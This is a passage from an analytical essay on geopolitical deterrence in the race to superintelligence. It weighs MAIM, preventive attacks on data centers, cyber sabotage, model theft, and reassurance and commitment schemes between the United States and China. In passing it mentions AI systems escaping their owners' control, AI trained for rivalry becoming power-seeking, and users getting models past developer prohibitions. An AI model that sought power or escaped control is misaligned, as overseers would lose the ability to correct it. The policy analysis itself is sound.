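MAD is deterrence by punishment, so it requires a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike and could be used to retaliate. Retaliation doesn't have to be quick, because the attacker knows in advance that a submarine can fire days later. Tan compares nuclear deterrence with the AGI race and finds no credible equivalent of this second strike, because once a state has deployed a superintelligence that gives it a decisive strategic advantage, its rivals can no longer punish it.

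MAIM moves the threat earlier, to while the project is still unfinished. This is deterrence by denial, and it can work only until the project is finished. If the rival learns of the project too late, or its sabotage fails with no time for another attempt, it has nothing left to threaten. The TIME op-ed obscures this by warning that a destabilizing project will provoke "retaliation", although the project's owner will not yet have attacked anyone.

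Denial also has to be more reliable than punishment. Suppose that a nuclear first strike would gain the attacker 100 if nobody retaliated, and that retaliation would cost it 10,000. With *r* for the chance of retaliation, striking is worth

(1 − *r*) × 100 − *r* × 10,000,

which is negative once *r* is above about 1 percent. Now suppose that superintelligence is also worth 100 to the state that gets it, and that trying for it costs 10. With *q* for the chance that rivals stop the project, trying is worth

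(1 − *q*) × 100 − 10,

which is negative only if *q* is above 90 percent. If rivals stop the project, the state has lost its investment but is otherwise no worse off than if it had never tried. The threat of destruction can deter even when it is doubtful, while the threat of malfunction has to be close to assured.

Two things could lower that 90 percent. First, fear of sabotage could force a racer to spend 40 instead of 10, mostly on protection. Then 60 percent would be enough, as long as the protection didn't push *q* below that. Hendrycks and Khoja count this burden as a benefit of MAIM even if no attack ever takes place. Second, the attack could harm the racer beyond the loss of the project. If this extra harm were 50, trying would be worth (1 − *q*) × 100 − 10 − 50*q*, and 60 percent would again be enough. The upper steps of the ladder supply this extra harm, so MAIM deters best when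 it includes some of the punishment that its proponents hope states will never need to inflict.

Hendrycks and Khoja see an advantage in MAIM not depending on retaliation. A nuclear power has to know who attacked it before it can strike back, but a racer can be deterred without knowing who would sabotage its project, because the prospect of failure is discouraging whoever causes it. They accept that MAIM does not meet the textbook conditions for MAD, but consider this a weak objection because MAD worked for decades without always meeting them.

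MAIM is also meant to protect MAD. In the podcast, Hendrycks worried that a superintelligence could design missile defenses good enough to make retaliation ineffective, which would end nuclear deterrence as it now exists. Preventing a state from building a superintelligence first would preserve that deterrence.

Hendrycks and his coauthors do not expect MAIM to last as long as MAD has. They hope it will delay superintelligence for some years, until states have reliable verification. Rivals might then allow superintelligence to be developed on acceptable terms, which for Hendrycks would mean a multilateral project or a clear plan for sharing the benefits. In the meantime, he expects the United States and China to keep competing in robotics, drones and chips.

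### Security that stops criminals but not states

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) examine a similar standoff, which they call "Threat of Sabotage". They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favor an international halt to frontier AI. They are much less sure than Hendrycks and colleagues about whether a standoff would come about by default, what it would look like and whether it would last.

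On this view, stability depends on how well states can see each other's projects, how well they can sabotage them, and the breakout time, which is how long a state needs to advance in secret beyond the permitted level. Detection and response together must take less time than a breakout. If a breakout takes 12 months, spies need 5 months to notice it, and a government needs another 4 to decide and act, there are 3 months to spare. If better AI researchers cut the breakout time to 6 months, deterrence fails, even though the spies and saboteurs are as good as before.

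For mutual threats of sabotage to restrain the race, labs must keep criminals and terrorists from stealing their models, because a stolen model could spread beyond anyone's control. But their security must also be weak enough for Chinese or American intelligence services to see inside a rival country's labs and, if necessary, do damage. States have far more money and skill than criminal gangs, but it would be hard for a lab to set its security at a level that stops only the gangs. Any gang could also exploit a flaw left open for a foreign government if it found it.

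Barnett and Scher suggest ways to widen the margin. States could lengthen breakout times by dismantling data centers and chip plants, much as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. They could ban data centers in bunkers or on submarines. If AI systems could already automate AI research, breakout might be so quick that states would have to delete those systems and go back to weaker ones. Verifying the deletion would be difficult because a state could keep a copy.

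States might also run out of ways to attack. Each act of sabotage can reveal a weakness that the victim then fixes, so the threat may stop working after repeated use. Barnett and Scher list this as an open question, along with whether leaders would order severe attacks on a rival outside wartime.

They rate the standoff against three other futures: an international halt, an American national project to build advanced AI first, and a continuation of today's light regulation. "Lock-in" means harmful values or an authoritarian regime becoming permanent.

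| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgments, not measurements. The proposal is appealing because threats of sabotage would slow AI down, which lowers the risk of losing control, and they need less cooperation than a treaty. But the risk of war is rated as high as in an outright American race. Barnett and Scher also warn that the standoff addresses only the fear of domination. Even if the United States and China could promise not to dominate each other, they might still rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it.

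With enough monitoring and dismantling, the standoff would resemble the halt that Barnett and Scher prefer. Hendrycks and Khoja also describe deterrence as a path to cooperation. They argue that states rarely accept intrusive inspection without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage would give them one.

### If cyber defenses improve

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat deterrence as a possible alternative to racing, and they take MAIM seriously without endorsing it. Their main worry is that cyberattack and covert sabotage, the lower steps of the escalation ladder, may stop working. Frontier projects will probably have much better security as the stakes rise, and they may be able to use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix their own weaknesses. Better surveillance could also make it harder for insiders to do damage. If these milder methods failed,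 deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes.

The example of the losing state shows how this could happen. Covert sabotage with a 20 percent chance of success was worth 17 to that state, so it tried sabotage first. If better defenses cut the chance to 4 percent, the state gains an average of 4.4 from sabotage but loses 5 by attempting it, so it no longer tries. A strike is still worth 16, so the state now goes straight to a strike it would previously have kept in reserve. Security that is good against hackers but useless against missiles therefore makes the standoff more dangerous, and a company could cause this just by protecting its trade secrets.

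Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a rival with weak cyber forces might see a strike as its only option even if other states could still use sabotage. They also imagine a government that fires on a data center because it wrongly believes a rival is training its most advanced model there. The government might make this mistake because the rival has begun to hide its work.

Deterrence also requires everyone involved to understand it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recall a saying from the Cuban missile crisis that there is always someone who "doesn't get the word". Governments would have to keep renewing their shared understanding, because what counts as a dangerous AI project changes with the technology, whereas a nuclear weapon does much the same thing from year to year.

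Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect MAIM to be temporary at best. Attacks on data centers do not stop researchers from finding more efficient methods or designing better chips. After enough such progress, and with better ways to spread training across many sites, a state could pass today's frontier without a giant data center for anyone to attack. They think escalation would be quite plausible if the rivals were still threatening each other then.

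MAIM could improve or worsen AI safety. Delay would give researchers more time to learn how to control advanced systems. But states in a standoff would want AI that could outmaneuver a powerful adversary, and training AI for that purpose might make it more inclined to seek power for itself. States would probably train AI to favor their own interests even without MAIM, so it is unclear how much MAIM would add to this danger.

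Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence, because a race would also raise the risk of nuclear war and they cannot tell which risk is greater. They think deterrence would be most worth considering if there were strong evidence that an AI catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage was close and states had few other ways to prevent it.

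## The view that preventive attack is unlikely and sabotage threats will not hold

MAIM can hold back a race only if governments expect their rivals to attack and expect the attacks to work. Burdette and Demelash doubt that AI would often drive states to war. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (April 2025), argue that threats of sabotage lack most of what makes nuclear deterrence effective. If both pairs are right, a state that races is in less danger than Katzke and Futerman feared, and its rivals are less able to restrain it than Hendrycks and colleagues hoped.

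### Four variables

Burdette and Demelash build on the bargaining theory of war, including Fearon's 1995 article and the work of Debs and Monteiro. They identify four variables that affect the likelihood of preventive attack: the shift in power that a state expects, how well an attack would work, what the state would lose by attacking, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems.

The size, speed and duration of the expected shift in power all matter. In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues' volume, Mueller lists what enthusiasts think AGI could give a state: weapons that nobody can defend against, defenses that stop even a large nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and the means to manipulate a rival's political system. A laggard would have more time to respond if armies and companies took years to put AGI to use. Mueller assumes that AGI will not arrive before the 2030s and will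 then take more than a few years to spread. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, expects AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. Even if Brundage is right, a country would still have to turn that ability into weapons and train its forces to use them.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, disagrees that a slow approach is safer. She argues that the longer states are unsure of each other's capabilities, the more chances they have to miscalculate, so a fast and open race might be more stable. Burdette and Demelash are concerned instead with a state that correctly sees itself falling behind. A slow race could reduce that danger while prolonging the risk of miscalculation.

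The next variable is whether an attack would prevent the decline or only postpone it. Mueller points out that an operation small enough to conceal may also do little damage, which makes deniable attacks less attractive than they look. The record of cyber operations supports him. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) finds that publicly known operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations. But he thinks AI could change this, mainly by easing the shortage of human experts that has limited such attacks.

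The resources needed for an attack are harder to judge for AI than for ordinary war. Invading a country always takes a lot, while some ways of attacking an AI project take very little, and Mueller notes that a state may try such an attack even if its chance of success is tiny. Retaliation in kind may not deter a state that is behind in the race. If each side destroyed the other's data centers, that state would lose less than the leader and might welcome the exchange.

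The last variable is how a state expects its rival to behave once the rival is stronger. For Burdette and Demelash, this behavior includes making excessive demands as well as going to war. Britain let the United States overtake it around 1900 without a fight, partly because few people in London expected the Americans to use their new strength against Britain.

The example of the state with no chance of winning the race shows how these variables combine. An attack with a 60 percent chance of success was worth 120 to that state and cost it 50. But this assumed that AGI would certainly make the rival dominant, and that the rival would certainly exploit its dominance. Let *b* be the chance that AGI brings dominance and *h* the chance that a dominant rival would exploit it. If losing the race does no harm otherwise, the state attacks when

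120 × *b* × *h* > 50, which means *b* × *h* > 0.42.

A government that puts both chances at 60 percent gets 0.36 by multiplying them. That is too low to justify an attack, so it waits, even though it thinks each danger is more likely than not. This is one reason to expect preventive attacks to be rare, since several things have to look likely at once.

### A low probability of war

Burdette and Demelash apply their variables to three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, has the same conclusions.

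The second finding conflicts with most of the debate, in which the attacker is the state that has fallen behind. The likely reasons follow from the four variables. A state that already has AGI knows what AGI can do, while a state without it has to rely on forecasts. The state with AGI might also have better cyber weapons and better defenses, so its attack would be more likely to succeed and retaliation would hurt it less. But a secure lead might leave it with little reason to attack.

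If the United States gets AGI first, this finding implies that it is the more likely attacker. That prospect could also give China a stronger motive to attack while the American project is unfinished, because a Chinese government that expected an American attack after the race would raise its estimate of *h*.

In *Import AI 430*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) quotes the later version of the paper on when the danger is greatest. Leaders would have to believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and the risk is higher still if they expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. In the extreme case, they "might roll the iron dice" if they think that losing the race would put them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, and that they can use force without starting a general war.

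Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, write that escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and do not cooperate. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an attack. Burdette and Demelash's low estimate is for war, and a state could damage a rival's training run without causing a war. Root's games between the United States and China, in which mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, are also consistent with much sabotage and little war. But "unavoidable" is too strong even for sabotage, because a rational government that doubted AGI's importance, or its own ability to stop a rival's project, would have good reason not to escalate.

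### Whether a small lead could mean domination

Wildeford and Delaney break MAIM down into a chain of claims: the first state to build superintelligence can dominate the world, China would rather risk war than be dominated by the United States, and the United States would rather slow down than fight China. If all three hold, both countries settle for restraint. Wildeford and Delaney assume that the United States leads, though they think much of the logic would apply if it did not. They test the chain as a prediction of how states will behave.

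They doubt the first link for three reasons. Progress might not jump suddenly, in which case nobody would get far ahead. They estimate that China was only about six months behind in early 2025. China could also steal the leading model, and they think it very likely could have done so with the security in place then. Finally, nuclear powers could probably harden their arsenals enough to retaliate even without the best AI.

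Hendrycks and Khoja reply that today's gap of a few months is a poor predictor of the gap during an intelligence recursion. They add that most frontier AI companies plan to start one, and that governments cannot base their security on the hope that the companies are wrong.

This answers the point about small leads, since much faster research could turn a lead of months into one of years. The companies' plans are weaker evidence because a company can intend to automate its research and fail, but even unproven plans could frighten a rival government.

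The reply answers the point about nuclear weapons much less well. Hendrycks and Khoja say superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence, which is the possibility in dispute. They do not explain how a superintelligence would find every submarine or defeat the countermeasures that Fearon describes. They can argue here too that leaders' fear is enough, but then MAIM depends on leaders believing in a capability that may never exist.

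### Comparing MAIM with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make mutual assured destruction work and argue that MAIM has none of them in the same form. Two concern red lines and visibility, which raise the separate problem of recognizing a threatening project. The other differences are these:

| Nuclear deterrence | Wildeford and Delaney's doubt about AI |
|---|---|
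| The victim knows who attacked | Advanced AI could imitate another country's methods and hide the attacker |
| The ability to retaliate survives a first strike | Nobody knows whether it would survive an AI-enabled attack |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | The victim may rebuild or move its training elsewhere |
| Weapons stay inert until someone launches them | An AI system may escape its owner's control |
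| Both sides understand the arrangement | Few governments have considered MAIM |

Hendrycks and Khoja consider most of this comparison mistaken because MAIM does not depend on retaliation. This answers the first two doubts in the table. A saboteur has to know whose project it wants to stop, which is usually obvious, and it doesn't have to survive an attack by a superintelligence, because its rival hasn't built one yet.

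The doubt about success is more serious, because a threat of denial must be almost certain to succeed. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that MAIM depends on the assumption that a successful attack would forestall smarter-than-human AI. Hendrycks and Khoja point to the poor security of most labs and to fragile supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. These weaknesses make some disruption likely, but a racer could survive a great deal of disruption and still build smarter-than-human AI.

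The danger of losing control of an AI makes MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence, because a state could cause a catastrophe without meaning to attack anyone. But it also strengthens the motive for sabotage, even among allies of the state that is racing.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a racer that gives up loses its program, just as it would to sabotage, so it might as well keep going and hope the sabotage fails. David Abecassis makes a similar argument about a dedicated rival.

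Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats would be useful even against such a racer. It would have to spend money on protection, which would leave less for research, and mild sabotage of the riskiest methods might push it toward safer ones. If it kept going, other states would have clearer evidence of its intentions. These are real benefits, but they amount to slowing the racer down. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that in practice no state would keep going no matter what if it expected such a strong response. Their only evidence is the setbacks they have just described, which a government might accept if it thought its survival depended on winning.

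### Would governments carry out the threat?

Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that governments would act as MAIM requires. Most people regard training an AI model as normal business and firing missiles at a data center as outrageous. For MAIM to hold, governments would have to see some training runs as acts of war. They would also have to be very confident that AI was about to make a rival dominant, especially if their own AI was not far behind. Delaney reports that Chinese elites doubt that large language models will keep improving enough with scale.

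Erica Lonergan would probably see some merit in these doubts. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) gives MAIM as an example of the hype about military AI, and she finds such hype especially common among technologists and practitioners in the AI sector.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little encouragement to spy on a rival's AI projects and prepare attacks on them, because that is their job. They expect Chinese analysts to be as alert as American ones. Norms could also change, as they did with mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

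The first part of this reply shows that states will probably have plans for sabotage, but a president or party leader still has to decide to use them, and governments never carry out many of their plans. The comparison with 1930 is also less helpful than it seems, because governments accepted nuclear deterrence after they had seen what the bomb did to two cities and watched years of tests. Under MAIM, they would have to accept the danger of superintelligence before anyone had built it. A dramatic advance in a weaker system might persuade them of the danger in time, but it might equally persuade them to race.

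The leader could also deter the sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might then choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. They think the United States could strengthen this effect by committing in advance to massive retaliation and protecting its data centers. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear understandings between the two countries.

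Hendrycks and Khoja regard sabotage of a bid for total dominance as self-defense, which could make it easier to justify but does not make it safe to carry out. Their argument that vague threats can deter also supports the other side. They note that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to destructive cyberattacks, and that nobody has taken down the US power grid. If such hints protect the grid, they might also protect a data center that the United States considers vital. MAIM works only if China fears American superintelligence more than American retaliation, and Hendrycks and Khoja's reply does not establish that it would.

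The last condition is that the leader is willing to slow down. Wildeford and Delaney think that American politics could work for or against a settlement with China. Opponents would call it weakness or surrender to blackmail, while fear of war might lead the United States to accept a settlement it should have refused. They also note that a settlement would preserve today's balance of power, and that the United States may not want to give up a chance to make the world more democratic. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to prefer a settlement, with mutual visibility and leverage, to an all-out race. This is plausible if both sides think they might lose, but less so for a government that expects to win and doubts that its rival will attack.

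### Following instead of attacking

A state that has fallen behind can also copy the leader's methods, steal its models, or buy chips and access to AI services. If this keeps it close, it has little reason to risk an attack. In his chapter, Mueller suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting the United States win the race to AGI and then trying to make better use of the technology. China would prioritize espionage, and damaging the American project could be counterproductive because it would interrupt the research China wanted to steal. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control and use an AGI that a private company had built.

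A reader defending MAIM in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's essay argued that stealing model weights is a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between states. Theft does narrow the gap, but it doesn't stop the leading state's project. A government could also tolerate years of theft, even though it would never tolerate bombing.

A follower's main difficulty is its shortage of chips. A thief still needs computers to run a stolen model, and most advanced clusters are in the United States. If the leader can run 100,000 AI researchers, a laggard with the same model and a fifth as many chips can run only 20,000. The shortage would also limit Mueller's fast follower, because a country needs chips to use AGI throughout its economy and armed forces as well as to train it.

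While AI improves gradually, this may not matter much. If the follower steals a new model every six months, it is never more than about six months behind in AI quality, and it may find better uses for the chips it has. During an intelligence explosion, the same delay matters far more. If progress is ten times faster, as in the earlier example, a six-month-old model is behind by what used to be five years of progress. To stay within what used to be six months of progress, the follower would have to steal a new copy every 18 days.

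If the thefts then stopped, the follower would have to rely on its own research. With a fifth of the chips, it might do two months' worth of progress each month while the leader did ten, so the gap would grow by eight months every month. (This assumes that progress is proportional to chips. The follower would probably do somewhat better than that, since extra chips tend to bring smaller and smaller gains.)

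Buying has a similar weakness, because the seller can refuse to sell. Mueller mentions Japan in 1941 as a case where strategic desperation led to a disastrous war. That desperation came largely from an American embargo that had cut off most of Japan's oil. A country that depended on foreign chips or AI services could face a similar choice if the leader in the AI race cut it off near the end.

Following is therefore a good alternative to attack when progress is gradual, which is also when states have the least reason to attack. It works much less well in the scenario that most worries Hendrycks and Khoja, and some states cannot follow at all. Delaney thinks Russia has more reason to attack than China does because Russia cannot compete. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that countries with weak AI programs might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of stealing the best models or disrupting the projects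 that make them.

### If leaders become convinced

The argument that preventive attack is unlikely depends largely on leaders not expecting AGI to transform the balance of power. Without that expectation, they have no reason to take great risks to stop it. Anyone who persuades them otherwise, perhaps to make them take AI safety seriously, may also give them a motive to attack. Clark describes this as a trap for people who work on AI policy. He writes that most of them would find it crazy to keep governments uninformed, but that Burdette and Demelash's findings show informing them could make an attack more likely.

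Burdette and Demelash can count leaders' doubts about superintelligence as a reason to expect peace, while Wildeford and Delaney see the same doubts as a reason that MAIM will fail to restrain the race. MAIM's supporters need leaders to take superintelligence seriously enough to threaten sabotage, but convincing them would weaken one of the main reasons for expecting few attacks.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of research on preventive action against AI programs, notes that uncertainty might discourage leaders from taking great risks but might also make the pressure to attack especially strong. A government that cannot rule out being dominated may not want to wait for proof before attacking.

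Keeping leaders ignorant would also be a poor way to keep the peace. Companies advertise their plans, and a visible breakthrough could convince a government of the threat within days. The government would then have to choose between attacking and waiting, without having thought about retaliation or talked to its rival. Early warning at least allows time for both. Leaders who learn about the danger of losing control of AI may also become more cautious with their own projects, although it also gives them another reason to fear a rival's.

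Some obstacles to attack do not depend on doubt about AGI. In the earlier example, suppose a government thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a dominant rival would exploit its position. If it also thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AGI would make the rival dominant, *b* × *h* is 0.40, just below the 0.42 at which it would attack. If a briefing raises its estimate of the second chance to 90 percent, the product rises to 0.72, and the government attacks. But if the attack had only a 30 percent chance of success instead of 60, the threshold would be 0.83, and the same briefing would not lead to an attack. Frelinger and Mueller favor making AI projects more resilient, which would lower the chance of success however strongly leaders came to believe in AGI.

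## The view that reassurance and resilience work better than threats

A government that fears an attack on its AI project can threaten its rivals or try to give them less reason to attack. In the earlier example, a losing state's choice depended on *b*, the chance that AGI would make its rival dominant; *h*, the chance that the rival would exploit its dominance; and the attack's chance of success, which was 60 percent. Reassurance lowers *h*, and better protection of data centers lowers the attack's chance of success.

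Modest reassurance and protection can together prevent an attack that neither would prevent alone. If the state puts *b* and *h* at 80 percent each, their product is 0.64, above the 0.42 threshold at which it attacks. Reassurance that lowers *h* to 60 percent reduces the product to 0.48, which is still above the threshold. Protection that cuts the attack's chance of success to 50 percent raises the threshold to 0.50, which is still below 0.64. With both measures, the product of 0.48 is below the threshold of 0.50, so the state waits.

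### The case against threats

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) replied to Hendrycks and colleagues within weeks in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, calling the threat to sabotage a rival's project "unilateral and coercive". They worried most that nobody would know when the project had become dangerous enough to attack. Each government would therefore study the other's AI work almost obsessively and often misread it. They warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also lists the difficulty of observing such thresholds as one limit of comparing AI with nuclear weapons.

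Threats can increase the fear that prompted them. A lab that expects sabotage has reason to hide its work and to hurry. Its rival then sees less of that work, becomes more suspicious, and may attack sooner.

Rehman and his coauthors also doubted that the threat was credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. This is a better argument against missile strikes than against covert sabotage, and an attacker might need to reach only the few sites that can train the most advanced models. Doubting the threat is also in some tension with the warning about a hair trigger, since governments shouldn't fear a threat they don't believe. The two claims are consistent if governments doubt the threat in ordinary times but can't safely ignore it in a crisis.

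Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would bring. They argue that poor intelligence about rivals and sudden breakthroughs would frighten states even without the doctrine, and that agreed rules for escalation should calm matters. This is persuasive if governments are already preparing to sabotage each other's projects. Michael Mazarr of RAND gives a reason to think they are not in his essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. According to most reports, Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching, and they care about spreading AI through the economy as much as about having the best model. If so, an American threat would create a fear that Beijing does not yet have.

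### Mazarr's alternative

Mazarr's proposal combines mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Mazarr bases it on a forecast that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps and reach some fields long before others. New discoveries would still need testing, and new products would still need factories. If the forecast is right, no rival would face a single moment when it must attack or submit. Powell's model of war supports this inference, because a slow shift in power leaves time for concessions.

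Under mutual restraint, the United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress, and would avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest they are trying to subjugate others. Assurance means being open about military posture and cooperating against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. Mazarr admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough.

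Resilience is therefore the center of the strategy. The United States would disperse, conceal, harden and duplicate parts of its AI infrastructure, and defend it against hackers and missiles. It would also prepare the rest of society for AI-enabled attacks and accidents, with stronger cybersecurity, protected power and water systems, and plans for keeping services running during disruptions. Mazarr expects these smaller dangers to accumulate well before any one country could dominate, and destroying a rival's data centers would not remove them.

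The strategy also calls for close intelligence on Chinese AI and enough American investment to avoid falling decisively behind. Mazarr calls the whole strategy "Resilient Equilibrium". He compares it to the second-strike forces that kept the nuclear peace, whereas he thinks MAIM would make the first strike a standing policy.

Some of these measures conflict. A concealed data center is harder to bomb but also harder to inspect, and if China copied the American approach, American intelligence agencies would learn less about Chinese AI. Chinese leaders may also mistake investment meant only to keep up for an attempt to race ahead. The forecast of how an AI advantage would arrive matters even more. Mazarr accepts that leaders might act rashly if they expected a sudden advantage, and that one dramatic threshold could change his assessment. An intelligence explosion would be such a threshold.

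### The fear of being trampled

*Demonstrating Restraint*, by L. C. R. Patell of GovAI and Oliver Guest of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, starts from the harder case, in which the United States is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage or its rivals think it is. Patell and Guest use the word "trampling" for the outcome those rivals fear most, in which the United States uses its advantage to threaten their survival as sovereign states. A country can lose markets, influence and even a local war without being trampled. A government that expects to be trampled may accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent it.

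They define restraint as the United States deciding not to trample its adversaries, even if it easily could. The United States could still build the most powerful AI first and grow far richer than everyone else. Katzke and Futerman, by contrast, propose that states refrain from building superintelligence at all.

It can make sense to ask the American government for promises even though American companies are building the most capable AI. The government buys from these companies, and rivals may see no difference between the two. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as part of American state power.

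Some Americans would also object to making concessions to an adversary. Patell and Guest answer that the concessions would serve the United States' own interests, because even a preventive war that it won would badly harm it. The United States made similar choices in the Cold War, when it sometimes designed its nuclear forces to favor stability over the ability to win a nuclear war.

### What makes a promise believable

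A U.S. promise not to trample other countries might not hold. The United States would become far stronger, so a penalty for breaking the promise that looks large today might look trivial later. Its leaders or their aims might also change, perhaps because of that power.

Patell and Guest adapt Fearon's work on signaling into a simple game. The leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. The leader sends a signal, and its rival then decides whether to start a preventive war. If there is no war, the leader gains its advantage and chooses whether to trample the rival. Suppose trampling is worth 100 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one, and each side loses 50 in a war.

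A leader might try to prove its good intentions by accepting an immediate loss, for example by scrapping some of its weapons. To avoid the war, a restrained leader would accept a loss of up to 50, while an aggressive leader would accept up to 150 because it would also get to trample its rival afterward. The rival learns nothing from the loss, because an aggressive leader would accept any loss that a restrained one would. A series of later losses fails in the same way if the leader has to bear them whatever it does.

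The leader can instead do what scholars of international relations call tying hands, which means accepting a penalty that it suffers only if it breaks its promise. If the penalty is at least 100, even an aggressive leader does better by keeping its word, so the rival no longer needs to know which kind of leader it faces. The usual penalty is damage to a leader's reputation, which is unlikely to come near 100. American voters might not mind a broken promise to a foreign adversary if they gained from it, and other countries would struggle to punish a state that no longer needed them.

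A deposit has the same effect but puts something more concrete at stake. The leader hands over something valuable in advance and gets it back by behaving well. But the deposit must also be worth at least as much as the leader would gain from trampling, and AI makes that gain larger.

A change of leaders is dangerous whenever the penalty is too small to deter an aggressive leader. If the rival would lose 200 by being trampled, it will wait only while it thinks the chance of facing an aggressive leader is at most 50/200, or 25 percent. Suppose an American advantage lasted through three presidential elections, each with a 10 percent chance of producing such a leader. The chance of getting at least one would be 27 percent, so the rival would attack even if it trusted the current president completely.

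### Measures the United States could take now

Regular diplomacy is the easiest measure to take, but also the one other governments can most easily dismiss, because an aggressive government would say the same things. It allows American officials to repeat their assurances as circumstances change and to find out whether anyone believes them. Appointing military and political leaders with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty would add some evidence, though foreign governments may not know the record or may doubt that it would survive such a change in power.

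Congress could attach greater consequences to a broken promise by taking back some control over war. Presidents have often ordered limited attacks without its approval, and under current law they can keep some covert operations from most of its members indefinitely. Patell and Guest suggest requiring consultation before the first use of force and closing the gaps in reporting. Depending on its wording, a new law could miss some AI-enabled attacks. A 2014 bill, for example, covered combat involving members of the armed forces for more than a week, so it might not have applied to an AI-enabled attack that used no soldiers and ended the same day.

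The Pentagon could also open its most secret weapons programs to more members of Congress and declare that it would use AI-derived weapons only in response to aggression. The president would lose some secrecy and freedom to act. New rules for such weapons might also convince a rival that the weapons were about to arrive, and cause the panic the rules were meant to prevent.

AI developers write model specifications, which describe how they intend their systems to behave. A developer could add respect for other countries' sovereignty, so that a model would refuse to help violate it. Adding this would be easy, but guaranteeing that it works would be very difficult. Users can often get models to do things their developers prohibited, and anyone who has the weights can retrain the model. Even a model that always refused might help invent a technology that the armed forces could later use to violate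 another country's sovereignty, or help build a successor without the same limits.

Limits built into AI chips might be harder to remove. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie distinguish a promise that AI development will leave the balance of power among major states roughly unchanged from a promise that it will not threaten others' sovereignty, especially by undermining their nuclear deterrents. A leader could keep the promise about sovereignty and still pull ahead. But chips with these limits may take several years to develop, and a rival would have to know that the leader had no secret data center full of ordinary chips.

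### Measures that would bind more tightly

Patell and Guest describe three more speculative mechanisms, and they think it very unlikely that the United States would accept them today.

One way to make an American promise credible is escrow, in which a third party holds American property and gives it up if the United States breaks the promise. If the property were due back on a fixed date, the United States could wait until then to break its promise. AI chips avoid this problem, because American companies could use them remotely while another country kept them indefinitely. That country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked anyone. The United States might try to take them back by force, but it would then have to strike its victim and the country holding the chips at the same time. Escrow could also lose its force if AI created so much wealth that a sum that is large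 today came to matter little. Patell and Guest suggest using prized historical artifacts, which AI cannot make more plentiful. Other enemies could also attack chips held abroad, as Iran did when it attacked Amazon's data centers in the Gulf.

Active shields are weapons that work only for defense. A missile might disable itself on entering a rival's airspace, or a system might fire only after detecting an attack. The rival would have to be sure that such weapons made up most of the American arsenal and that nobody could remove their limits. The sensors would also have to resist deception from both sides. A rule about location is easier to enforce than a rule about who fired first, because the United States might fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons, and an enemy might hide a real attack to keep them locked.

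With automatic degradation, a first strike by the United States would trigger damage to its own assets, such as a power cut to important military data centers. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, if one party reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to continue relief. A country that accepted automatic degradation would have to worry about false alarms and about an enemy faking evidence of a first strike.

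### Whether promises can outlast an advantage

Hendrycks and Khoja write that states cannot trust a rival to refrain from using superintelligence against them, and that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances. This is the commitment problem, the strongest objection to restraint.

Patell and Guest largely accept this for a rival that is certain it will be trampled, and are more hopeful about rivals that are unsure. But they criticize Hendrycks and Khoja for ignoring the possibility of a state deliberately building trust.

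A promise may also need to hold only for a while. If the rival expects to catch up in five years, it needs protection for those five years. An escrow arrangement could provide that protection by returning the property a set time after American AI passes an agreed threshold. The two countries could use the interval to negotiate, and the rival could use it to improve its own AI. This reply is weaker if an intelligence explosion puts the leader permanently out of reach.

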